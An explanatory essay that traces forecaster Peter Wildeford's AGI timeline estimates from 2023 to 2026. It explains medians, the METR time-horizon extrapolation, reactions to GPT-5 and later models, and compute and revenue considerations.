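# Peter Wildeford's AI timeline estimates and how they changed

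## Peter Wildeford, the terms he uses and his estimates before 2025

Peter Wildeford is an AI policy researcher and professional forecaster. In August 2025, his median date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, was 2033. His latest dated estimate is a point on a chart in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a comparison of forecasters by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. The chart shows that he moved his estimate later between 2025 and 2026, but it has no year printed beside his name.

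The 2033 figure comes from Wildeford's post about OpenAI's GPT-5, titled *GPT-5*, which he published on 8 August 2025 in his newsletter, *The Power Law*. Other estimates appear in comment threads and social media posts. The estimates are hard to compare because his dates refer to different events, and he didn't say which event he expected in 2033.

### His work and his forecasting record

Wildeford, who used to publish as Peter Hurford, worked as a data scientist in industry for five years. In 2018 he and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises foundations and nonprofits on subjects from animal welfare to AI, as he recounted in *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum. (The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He later co-founded the Institute for AI Policy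 and Strategy, a think tank.

He has since changed jobs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, introduced him as Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network when he appeared on its podcast in April 2026. *Peter Wildeford*, his mentor page at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists the same job and describes the network as building bipartisan support for policies that prepare America for superintelligence. On the same page, he describes his work as "advocacy around AI safety, especially in DC."

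His reputation as a forecaster rests mostly on Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcome is known. Metaculus lists him as one of its Pro Forecasters, a group it hires out to organizations that want probabilities with written reasoning, and lists his subjects as AI, nuclear risks, Ukraine and supply chains. MATS calls him a top-20 forecaster on the site. He used the heading "#3 Top Forecaster" on a September 2025 newsletter post. A reader commenting on *Forecaster reacts* (2025), his article about AI progress, quoted an author's note that places him in the top 1% every year since 2022 but doesn't name the platform. The thread also contains a claim that he sits on the Metaculus board, which Metaculus's page about him doesn't support.

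Forecasters rise in these rankings by giving high probabilities to things that then happen and low ones to things that don't, over many questions with written rules and a closing date. Wildeford's rankings are good evidence that a 70% estimate from him is meaningful. They are much weaker evidence about the year AGI arrives, because nobody has yet had the chance to get that question right repeatedly. His EA Forum profile, whose newest post dates from August 2024, lists geopolitics and elections as his specialties, not AI.

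In a comment on an older version of his profile, Wildeford judged that institutions rarely use forecasts in ways that change a decision, and that much of the difficulty lies in asking the right question beforehand. He still thought it good for people to put numbers on their views and for society to grade experts on accuracy. The difficulty of asking the right question matters a lot for AGI forecasts.

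### Median, mode and interval

A forecast of a date is really a spread of probability over many dates, and a single year is one way of summarizing it. Take an invented forecast, made in January 2025, for some event in AI:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 10% | 15% |
| 2027 | 16% | 31% |
| 2028 | 10% | 41% |
| 2029 | 6% | 47% |
| 2030 | 5% | 52% |
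| 2031–2040 | 25% | 77% |
| 2041–2060 | 18% | 95% |
| After 2060, or never | 5% | 100% |

The modal year, meaning the single most likely one, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50%. The 90% interval runs from 2026 to 2060, leaving a 5% chance that the event comes earlier and a 5% chance that it comes later or not at all. Someone with this belief could honestly say either "most likely 2027" or "about even odds by 2030".

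The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided. The event can't happen before the forecast is made, so it could come only a few years before the mode but decades after it. Each of those later years is unlikely, but their combined probability is large enough to shift the median.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI forecast of that year, describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. Many readers took the title as the expected date, but in November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer." Comparing that mode with Wildeford's median of 2033 therefore makes the disagreement look bigger than it was.

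### AGI, transformative AI and the time horizon

AGI has no agreed definition, and the definition a forecaster chooses affects the date they predict. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that Metaculus's main AGI question has four conditions. FutureSearch defined AGI as the point when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and conceded that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters on its chart. Wildeford's position on that chart therefore assumes FutureSearch's definition, which may not be his.

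"Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI could match people at every kind of desk work and still take years to have that effect if regulation, construction or habit slowed its adoption, so the two milestones may have different dates.

Wildeford's August 2025 post doesn't define AGI, which is odd because two years earlier, in his reply to *Re existential security, what are your AGI timelines* (2023), he wrote, "I have trouble understanding what 'AGI' specifically refers to." He explained that he thinks in terms of resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, and that lacking them for AGI had held up his thinking. He may have settled on a meaning by 2025, but without one in the post, nobody could score the 2033 forecast from its wording alone.

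Much of his later reasoning uses a more precise measure, the time horizon, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR presented in March 2025. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, largely in software. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then among the best, this was about one hour, measured by how long a person takes, not how long the model runs. METR found that the best models of the time could reliably do only tasks of up to a few minutes, so people also quote horizons at 80% success. METR (2026) later warned against reading long horizons too literally. Its tasks are self-contained and include no repeated exchanges with a person,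 whereas most human projects that last months involve working with others. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could stand in for an employee on a three-year project.

Wildeford has also forecast this number, and he gave an interval for it, which he did not do for his 2033 AGI estimate. In a footnote to the August 2025 post, he reported that his model had predicted a 50% time horizon for GPT-5 of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which is inside that interval. One such result doesn't prove much, since a good forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the answer nine times out of ten, and a poor forecaster can match that rate by making them very wide. But anyone can check the forecast against METR's measurement.

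### The forecast of July 2023

Only one dated forecast of when advanced AI would arrive seems to survive from before 2025. It comes from the EA Forum session, which Wildeford opened on 18 July 2023, when he was co-CEO of Rethink Priorities. A reader asked for his AGI timelines. After explaining his trouble with the term, he chose a different event: AI with "the capability of autonomously causing existential risk," meaning AI that could by itself bring about human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. He took a name for it, "minimal menace," from the AI researcher Caroline Jeanmaire, and added that she might not agree with his numbers. They were:

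- a 5% chance of it happening before 2035
- a 20% chance before 2041
- a 50% chance before 2054
- an 80% chance before 2400

He called the distribution tentative and expected it might "change soon." It was also unconditional, meaning that it included the chance that humanity dies out from something else first, that war or another disaster sets AI back badly, or that governments delay it. Many AI forecasts instead assume that the world carries on roughly as normal.

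Wildeford's distribution is an extreme case of the skew in the invented example. He spread 45 percentage points of probability over the 19 years from 2035 to 2054, or more than two points a year, and the next 30 points over 346 years, or less than a tenth of a point a year. His 90% interval would have started in 2035 and ended some time after 2400, if it ended at all. Calling this "a 2054 forecast" gives the median correctly but leaves out nearly everything else, including the one in five chance he gave to the event taking more than 370 years or never happening.

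Wildeford's median was fairly conventional for its time. The well-known "biological anchors" framework was used to estimate when it would become affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks that people do. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky summarized the resulting forecast for transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Wildeford's median was almost the same, though for a different event, but his 80% date was three centuries later. He wrote that a forecaster should be able to reason from compute trends and algorithmic progress, but he showed no calculation, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from shared methods.

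In the same session, he gave a second forecast, about the state of the world at the end of 2100. He put 73% on a world that still looked broadly like 2023, in the sense that 2023 looked broadly like 1946, with plenty of change but no existential disaster and no explosive economic growth. His example of explosive growth was more than 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy would double in under three years. This is the closest he came in 2023 to forecasting transformative AI, and it implies that he thought the century would more likely than not end without it.

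Yet he also gave even odds that minimal menace AI would arrive before 2054. If he put only 27% on the world changing beyond recognition or suffering a catastrophe by 2100, then he must have put at least 23 percentage points on futures in which AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe exists by the early 2050s and life in 2100 is still recognizable. Perhaps he expected dangerous AI to be controlled, restricted, or less economically potent than many people assumed. Or he may not have carefully reconciled the two sets of numbers, since he described his views as incomplete and in flux, and doubted how seriously anyone should take a forecast more than 75 years out. Either way, 2054 was his median date for minimal menace AI, not for transformative AI or disaster. If minimal menace AI arrived by the end of 2070, he gave a 28% chance that an existential catastrophe attributable to it would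 follow within a century.

A commenter who thought "minimal menace" a good enough definition of AGI immediately challenged the 5% figure, asking whether GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had changed it, and what would happen in the other 95% of cases. The commenter thought AGI might need only more computing power and data, with no undiscovered ingredient, and that a training run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute could be possible within 6 to 12 months. This disagreement matters to the forecast because someone who thinks scaling is enough can estimate a date from the growth in spending, while someone who thinks ideas are still missing has to allow for decades of searching. A tail that runs past 2400 makes sense only if the forecaster puts substantial weight on missing ideas, or on war and policy delays.

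Although his median was distant, Wildeford said elsewhere in the session that AI risk was an urgent and large threat, even compared with other existential risks. He explained that Rethink Priorities had put nearly all of its work on the long-term future into AI that year. A 5% chance of AI capable of ending civilization arriving within twelve years is enough to justify that concern and focus.

In 2023 Wildeford gave a 5% chance that a dangerous capability would arrive before 2035, allowing for wars and moratoriums. In August 2025 his median for AGI fell before that year. If both forecasts were about the same event, he would have raised its probability about tenfold, but in 2025 he didn't define AGI or say whether he was allowing for wars and moratoriums. He must have changed his mind to some extent, since it is hard to find definitions far enough apart to account for a shift of twenty years,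 but we can't tell from the two statements how much.

None of Wildeford's EA Forum posts from late 2021 to August 2024 is about when AGI will arrive. They cover nuclear war, research management, a Python package for working with probabilities and a reading list on AI agents.

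## How he derives an AGI date from the length of tasks AI can complete

In spring 2025 Wildeford published *Forecaster reacts*, his article on METR's first time-horizon paper. METR had found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. It expected that if this trend continued, AI agents would be able to complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks within five years. Wildeford used the data to outline a range of possible futures for the automation of work in general. In an interview later in 2025, he described some futures where AI has little effect for a long time and others where it takes people's jobs within a few years.

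That April, readers who argued over the article quoted Wildeford's reasoning about software skills, but not his inputs or percentiles. The dates calculated below show how this kind of forecast behaves, and none of them is his.

### The formula

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, three numbers fix the date:

months to arrival = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

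The logarithm counts doublings. A required horizon eight times the current one is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

For example, if AGI requires a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have to grow 73-fold, or double about 6.2 times. That would take 43 months at seven months per doubling, ending in early 2029, or 25 months at four months per doubling, ending around September 2027.

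The trend doesn't determine which horizon counts as AGI, so the forecaster has to choose one. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, using the 2,000-hour work year from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the economics of software.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 2h17m | Arrival at 7 months each | Arrival at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
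| Work week (40 hours) | 4.1 | January 2028 | December 2026 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 6.2 | March 2029 | September 2027 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 9.8 | April 2031 | November 2028 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 13.1 | March 2033 | December 2029 |

Requiring a year of work instead of a month makes the target twelve times longer, but it delays the AGI date by only 25 months on the slow assumption and 14 on the fast one. The method's main attraction is that people can disagree widely about the threshold and still reach dates within a few years of each other.

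Forecasters disagree enormously about which task length to use as the threshold. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal noted that two of the forecasters behind AI 2027 had picked 1.5 months and 10 years for the same milestone, a superhuman coder. METR's extrapolation put the 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a blog post attacking short timelines, used the length of a thesis and got mid-2030 to 2040. A note added at the top of the post in 2026 reads, "It looks like I was wrong!"

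To get percentiles instead of one date, a forecaster gives each input a range, draws a value from each range, calculates the date, and repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times. As a crude version, if the eight dates in the table were equally likely, the median would fall around the start of 2029, with the earliest date about two years before it and the latest about four years after. Multiplying uncertain numbers together stretches the range further after the median than before it, even if the forecaster has no particular belief in a long tail.

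The resulting percentiles reflect only the uncertainties the forecaster includes. *The Customer Is the Builder* resampled METR's models 10,000 times to get a range of crossing dates, and warned that the range leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

### The starting point and the speed

METR has only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The confidence intervals for its time horizons often extend a factor of two in both directions. An error of that size in the starting horizon is one doubling, so it moves the formula's date by four to seven months and matters less than the threshold does. The lack of long tasks is more worrying, since a work month is over five times longer than anything METR has tested.

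An error in the doubling time matters more, because every doubling repeats it. The horizon grew faster after 2024 than the six-year trend suggests. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety organization Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025. METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

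titotal preferred to forecast from the long-run growth rate rather than the recent one, noting that Moore's law, the decades-long trend in computer chips, also had stretches of unusually fast growth that didn't last. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on METR's updated estimates, found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It expected this because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, would by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow as quickly as it had from a small base.

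The evidence that AI progress had sped up grew stronger in 2026. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a METR researcher made predictions about software engineering on 14 January and judged them "much too conservative" a month later. Anyone who relied on the seven-month figure alone in 2025 would have predicted slower progress than occurred, at least on this benchmark.

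### The choice of curve

A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on METR's chart because the vertical axis is logarithmic. Growth could also speed up or level off, and titotal's critique is mostly that the data can do little to rule out either possibility.

His target was AI 2027's timelines model, in which each forecaster gave roughly 40% to exponential growth and 40% to a "superexponential" curve. On the second curve, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

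first doubling time × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total time never exceeds ten times the first doubling time. AI 2027's first doubling took 4.5 months, so the curve reached an infinite horizon after 45 months. titotal observed that you could start from a horizon of one nanosecond, require one of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

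Under the same assumption, the horizon in the worked example becomes infinite by June 2031. If the first doubling after August 2025 takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less, the horizon reaches one work month in May 2028 and one work year in May 2029. If every doubling took seven months, it would only just have passed one work year by June 2031.

Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's forecasters, agreed in the comments that the exact function was fairly arbitrary but defended the idea behind it. He argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, because few new skills are left to learn by then. METR also sees a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case growth has to become superexponential at some point.

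I find that argument hard to fault, but the date depends on a rate that it doesn't provide. METR noted that in the AI 2027 group's later model, changing the one parameter that controls the rate can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted different curves to the same task results. A straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and a curve that bends upwards reached it ten months earlier, in November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029, a gap of about two and a half years. A third kind of curve, which levels off, almost never reached either horizon.

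An unidentified commenter under titotal's post reported a METR-based forecast with a median of 2030 and a probability of less than 10% for 2027. The commenter thought the forecast avoided many of titotal's objections but conceded that it didn't include enough uncertainty about the type of curve.

The first worry of some of Wildeford's readers was also that the trend would level off. One complained that an exponential looks very much like the bottom half of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* plotted the next model to be released against their curve and listed the paper first among premature predictions of a slowdown. The trend will presumably slow one day, but fitting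 a sigmoid to the data so far was a poor way to predict when.

### From software tasks to all cognitive work

Wildeford's main reservation was about the tasks. He guessed that software skill overstates total progress towards AGI because "software engineering skills are easier to train than other skills." Automated tests can check a program, which lets a model try, fail and try again very quickly. Most work gives slower and vaguer feedback. In the interview, he gave the example that he wouldn't find out whether listeners liked the episode until it was too late to do anything about it.

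There are two ways to put this into the formula, and they give quite different dates. If the horizon on messy work is a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks but doubles just as fast, that adds 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at seven months each, whatever threshold the forecaster chose. If the two horizons start equal but the one on messy work takes twice as long to double, the date for reaching a one-work-month horizon moves from March 2029 to October 2032, and higher thresholds are delayed even longer.

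METR's data favor the fixed delay. According to a summary by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, models did worse on the tasks that METR's researchers rated as messier, but improved on them at a similar rate. However, none of the tasks was as messy as original research, so the finding covers only less messy work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that progress outside software might well be slower, not just further behind.

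By 2026 the gap Wildeford described had become very wide. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research expected horizons of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check, but gave less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Under a literal reading of the table above, an AI with horizons that long would already be AGI.

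One of Wildeford's readers objected that forecasters care about coding because AI that codes well speeds up AI research, and the other skills follow. Wildeford himself said in the interview that AI good at programming could help build stronger AI and start a runaway feedback loop. But the loop also requires choosing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results, which is again work with poor feedback. If AI is weak at those parts, better coding speeds up research by less than the horizon suggests.

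The required success rate also matters, because few employers would keep a person who failed half the time. If an AI runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth. Requiring 80% success then adds 1.6 doublings, or 11 months at seven months per doubling. Requiring 99% adds 6.1 doublings, nearly as many as it takes to get from 2 hours 17 minutes to a work month. Real failures aren't this regular, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's published 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten.

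In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why models with hour-long horizons hadn't taken over hour-long work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, for example, and billions of people still write them. He pointed to reliability, the narrow range of tasks tested, and especially the way jobs bundle tasks together. An AI can easily be given an email to write, but a worker knows from the rest of the job that the email is needed and what the recipient already knows. An AI could therefore pass a threshold in the table well before employers can replace anyone with it.

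Running the formula backwards shows roughly what Wildeford's August 2025 median of 2033 would require. The middle of 2033 is 95 months after GPT-5. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach about 14 work years by then, which could mean a very demanding threshold, or a threshold of one work year with a fourteenfold discount for messy work. With a threshold of one work month and no discount, the doubling time would have to be about 15 months, roughly twice that of METR's long-run trend. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach around 16,000 work years. So if he got to 2033 by this route, he either expected growth to slow a lot or thought METR's tasks fell far short of the full range of human work.

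## How new models and compute spending moved his estimates

In a 2025 interview, when o3 was still OpenAI's latest reasoning model, Wildeford named two developments that would change his view of the pace of AI progress. The first was whether AI agents improved, since they hadn't been much use to him for chores like booking flights. He would expect rapid progress if good agents existed by December, but if they were "still kind of crap", large effects on jobs might take "several decades as opposed to several years." The second was whether reasoning models would keep improving quickly at math and science.

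### o3, GPT-4.5 and the four routes

Hopes for reasoning models had jumped in December 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated o3 and its benchmark results far exceeded expectations. Wildeford recalled in August 2025 that some people concluded reasoning models might take off and make 2025 a year of extremely fast progress. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025, and he found the public version underwhelming compared with the December results. He took the delay as a sign that something was making it hard to scale these models quickly.

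No record seems to survive of Wildeford's median AGI estimate from the months around the o3 demonstration. o3 could have moved his date earlier, and its slow release could have moved it later, without either change being recorded.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, raised doubts about the older approach of pre-training ever bigger models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had supposedly each used about ten times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than the model before. But GPT-4.5 didn't beat the best models of the time, and many people called it a disappointment. Wildeford thought the comparison was a little unfair, because GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training and its rivals did. He hoped GPT-5 would show what GPT-4.5 could do with that training added. But GPT-5 answered so quickly that he guessed OpenAI had built it on a smaller model, probably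 GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. He couldn't tell whether OpenAI had preferred speed or the bigger model hadn't helped.

By then he counted four ways to improve a model, each of which a company can scale separately:

- **Pre-training:** use more computing power or data, or better algorithms, in the first stage of training.
- **Reinforcement learning:** give the trained model many problems with known solutions and train it to solve them.
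- **Inference-time compute:** let the model think for longer and consider more possibilities before it answers.
- **Scaffolding:** give the model tools, such as web search or a calculator.

Wildeford compared AI progress to a rocket that had used up its first stage, pre-training, while the later stages were still burning, so he could doubt pre-training and still keep his date. METR's trend measures finished models, whatever made them better, so a stall on one route matters only if the others can't make up for it. However, the newer routes had short histories. Wildeford said nobody knew yet whether OpenAI could finish Stargate, its huge data-center project, scale all four routes tenfold and get a much better GPT-6.

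### GPT-5 and the unchanged median

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wildeford reviewed its benchmark results the next day and found small gains or none. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1. It did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and its advance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was in line with the trend. He also weighed the views of testers he trusted, such as the mathematician Daniel Litt, who didn't find it noticeably better for math work. Wildeford concluded that AI was moving "exactly as fast as I thought before" and kept his median at 2033.

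In the most precise part of this check, he forecast a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's range for the measurement was 1 to 4.5 hours, slightly wider than his 90% interval, so the result could hardly have shown his forecast to be wrong.

Whether GPT-5 was on trend also depends on which trend is used. *tdko's shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, compares the new result with METR's 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. If the horizon had doubled every four months since o3, GPT-5, which came out a little under four months later, would have reached about 2 hours 55 minutes, almost exactly what Wildeford predicted. At one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 2 hours 13 minutes, almost exactly what METR found. The match with Wildeford's prediction may be a coincidence, since his post doesn't give the inputs to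 his model. Still, the result gave anyone who had been relying on the faster trend a small reason to move their timeline later.

Wildeford did make one update, against the possibility that reinforcement learning could scale extremely fast. If it could, he argued, "GPT-5 should have leapt", and it hadn't. He first said this was enough to "rule out" very rapid gains, then said more cautiously that it weighed strongly against them. The cautious version is easier to defend, because he himself said OpenAI had built GPT-5 for ordinary users, about 98% of whom paid nothing, and had put speed, cost and ease of use first. A company with those priorities might release an unremarkable model even if its methods could produce a much better one.

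The post also helps explain why his median was so much later than a simple extrapolation. Extending METR's long-run trend to a threshold of one work month gives 2029. But Wildeford thought benchmarks made AI look better than it was, because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the ones that reinforcement learning improves most. He didn't know how well reinforcement learning would carry over to writing, research and analysis, and in his experience GPT-5 wrote worse when it thought for longer. Agents that operate a computer still underwhelmed him, seven months after OpenAI launched its first one. He gave far more reasons to expect a delay from messy work than a slowdown in METR's trend, though this doesn't prove that he added four years for messy work.

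### Should an on-trend result move the median?

A reader commented on the post that GPT-5 should have changed the median precisely because it was on trend. The reader argued that an on-trend result reduces the uncertainty around the mean waiting time without changing the mean itself. The mean is usually longer than the median because a few very long waits pull it up. Less uncertainty brings the two closer together, so the median should move later.

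The lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times because it can't go below zero and has a long right tail, shows the size of the effect. Its median is

median = mean × exp(−σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread. With a mean wait of 10 years and σ = 0.8, the median is 7.3 years. Cutting σ to 0.6 while keeping the mean at 10 raises the median to 8.4 years. Counted from August 2025, that would move the median from late 2032 to the end of 2033, although nothing surprising had happened.

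One model release can't remove that much uncertainty. If GPT-5 had cut σ from 0.8 to 0.78, the median would have moved by about six weeks, too little to notice in a forecast given to the nearest year. The reader conceded that the update "might be very small".

The assumption that the mean stays the same also has a problem. In a trend extrapolation, the wait is the number of doublings still needed divided by the speed of doubling. Suppose a forecaster is sure of the number but unsure of the speed, and a new model exactly matches the central forecast. The median estimate of the speed doesn't change, so the median wait doesn't either. But the mean wait gets shorter, because very slow progress, which produced the longest waits, now looks less likely. In the lognormal example, holding the median at 7.3 years and cutting σ to 0.6 lowers the mean from 10 years to 8.7. A consistent forecaster's mean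 has to stay the same only on average over all the results that might have come in.

Wildeford could keep his 2033 estimate without contradicting himself, at least if he derived it from a trend. The reader was right that Wildeford should have become more confident in it, but he gave no interval around 2033 before or after GPT-5, so there is no way to check whether he did.

### The short forecasts of autumn 2025

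Wildeford made three more forecasts on social media that autumn. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September, he expected a 50% time horizon of 2 to 4 hours. METR's estimate was about 1 hour 53 minutes, just under his range and below its estimate for GPT-5. This was the second result in a row that was lower than he expected. Neither miss was large compared with METR's margin of error, but any change they justified in his AGI date would be to a later one.

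On 15 October he wrote, "We're not getting AGI in 2027," which follows fairly directly from a 2033 median. If the time until AGI is lognormally distributed with a median in mid-2033, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is about 6% when σ is 0.8 and about 2% when σ is 0.6. A forecaster with either estimate might reasonably leave out the percentage in a short post.

On 2 November he gave a 90% interval of 4 to 20 years for automated science, or roughly late 2029 to late 2045. He didn't give a median, but if the distribution were lognormal, it would be about 9 years, in late 2034, and the most likely date would be about two years earlier. Automated science could come before AGI, since it needs fewer skills, or after it, since many experiments need laboratories and take time. A median so close to 2033 suggests that he hadn't changed his mind much since August.

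The upper end of that interval is more surprising, because it left only a 5% chance that automated science would take longer than 20 years. In 2023 he had given a 20% chance that AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe would arrive after 2400 or never. The events differ, but it's hard to see how someone could be 95% confident of automated science by 2045 and still think dangerous AI might well take centuries. He seems to have dropped most of the probability he had put on very late dates or never, which the change in his medians alone doesn't show.

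### Compute and revenue

Every way to improve models costs money, and by autumn 2025 many investors doubted that AI companies could keep paying. Wildeford took this worry seriously in *AI is probably not a bubble*, written in late October. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, had grown from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. But OpenAI had also agreed to a $300 billion cloud deal with Oracle and expected to lose money until 2030. It planned to grow its yearly revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years, which no US company had done in under seven.

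He thought the outcome depended on whether AI would improve fast enough to earn a return before the debts came due. He gave about a 30% chance of an AI-driven market correction within three years, with AI-heavy stocks falling more than 20%. He thought it most likely, at about 55%, that OpenAI would renegotiate some deals and raise money on worse terms while AI kept improving.

A serious market correction could delay AGI by cutting off money for data centers. Wildeford's three-year window for a correction ends in 2028, well before his median of 2033, but he didn't say whether that median allowed for such a delay. His historical comparison suggests the delay might be modest. Investors in Britain's railways lost fortunes in the crash of 1847, but the tracks stayed in use and helped the country industrialize. He added that AI data centers, unlike many of those railway lines, were busy as soon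 as they opened.

Revenue had little visible effect on his AGI date. In the GPT-5 post, Wildeford forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $32 billion at the end of 2025, almost twice the $17 billion that the companies had projected at the start of the year. By a later count, the figure was about $30.5 billion, close to his forecast, though he made it with less than five months left in the year. He still kept 2033 as his AGI date. He also argued in the post that models were already smart enough for many business uses, and that the main obstacles were speed, cost and reliability. If so, revenue can grow quickly without AGI getting any nearer.

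A reader of the bubble article argued that competition could wipe out profits even if AI transforms the economy, because several rich companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily. On that view, a crash in AI stocks would be poor evidence that AGI was far away.

Another reader accused him of a double standard. Wildeford had cited METR's trend as a reason to think AI might eventually automate the whole economy, although METR's tasks cover a small part of the economy and its headline figure is based on a 50% success rate. The criticism is partly fair, because he had raised similar doubts about METR's tasks himself. He also wrote in the October article that trends outside software and math were "not that fundamentally different". If he believed that, he had less reason to add years to his estimate for messy work, and his median should have moved to an earlier date. He didn't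 mention an AGI date in the article.

### After Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Progress sped up after the slow results of late summer 2025. METR measured a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. METR had first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, tdko noted, and lowered the figure after finding a fault in its modeling. In the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every two and a half months. That rate is rough, because METR had meanwhile added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones.

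The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. As Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explained, the test had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough. Only 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time.

Even so, a horizon that starts from Opus 4.6 and doubles every seven months reaches one work month around April 2028, compared with March 2029 when starting from GPT-5. Even the lowest horizon in METR's interval gives the end of 2028. A forecaster who kept the same threshold and doubling time would therefore have moved their date earlier, and one who also shortened the doubling time would have moved it earlier still. *METR Time Horizons* took the faster growth to suggest a median of three years to AGI, and the leading forecasters in the AI Futures Project's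 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier.

Wildeford had also claimed that GPT-5 ruled out very fast gains from reinforcement learning. He was right that 2025 wouldn't bring the explosion some people had expected after o3. But if reasoning models caused the acceleration, as Epoch AI concluded, he seems to have underestimated what reinforcement learning could do.

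Results on his two tests from the 2025 interview, math and practical errands, have since diverged. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored predictions made that January and found that progress in math had far exceeded them. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. Progress on practical errands had roughly matched the predictions. It was unclear whether an agent could yet organize a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 guests was well out of reach. This split fits Wildeford's view that easily checked skills improve first, so someone who shared that view could accept the progress in math without moving an AGI date by nearly as much.

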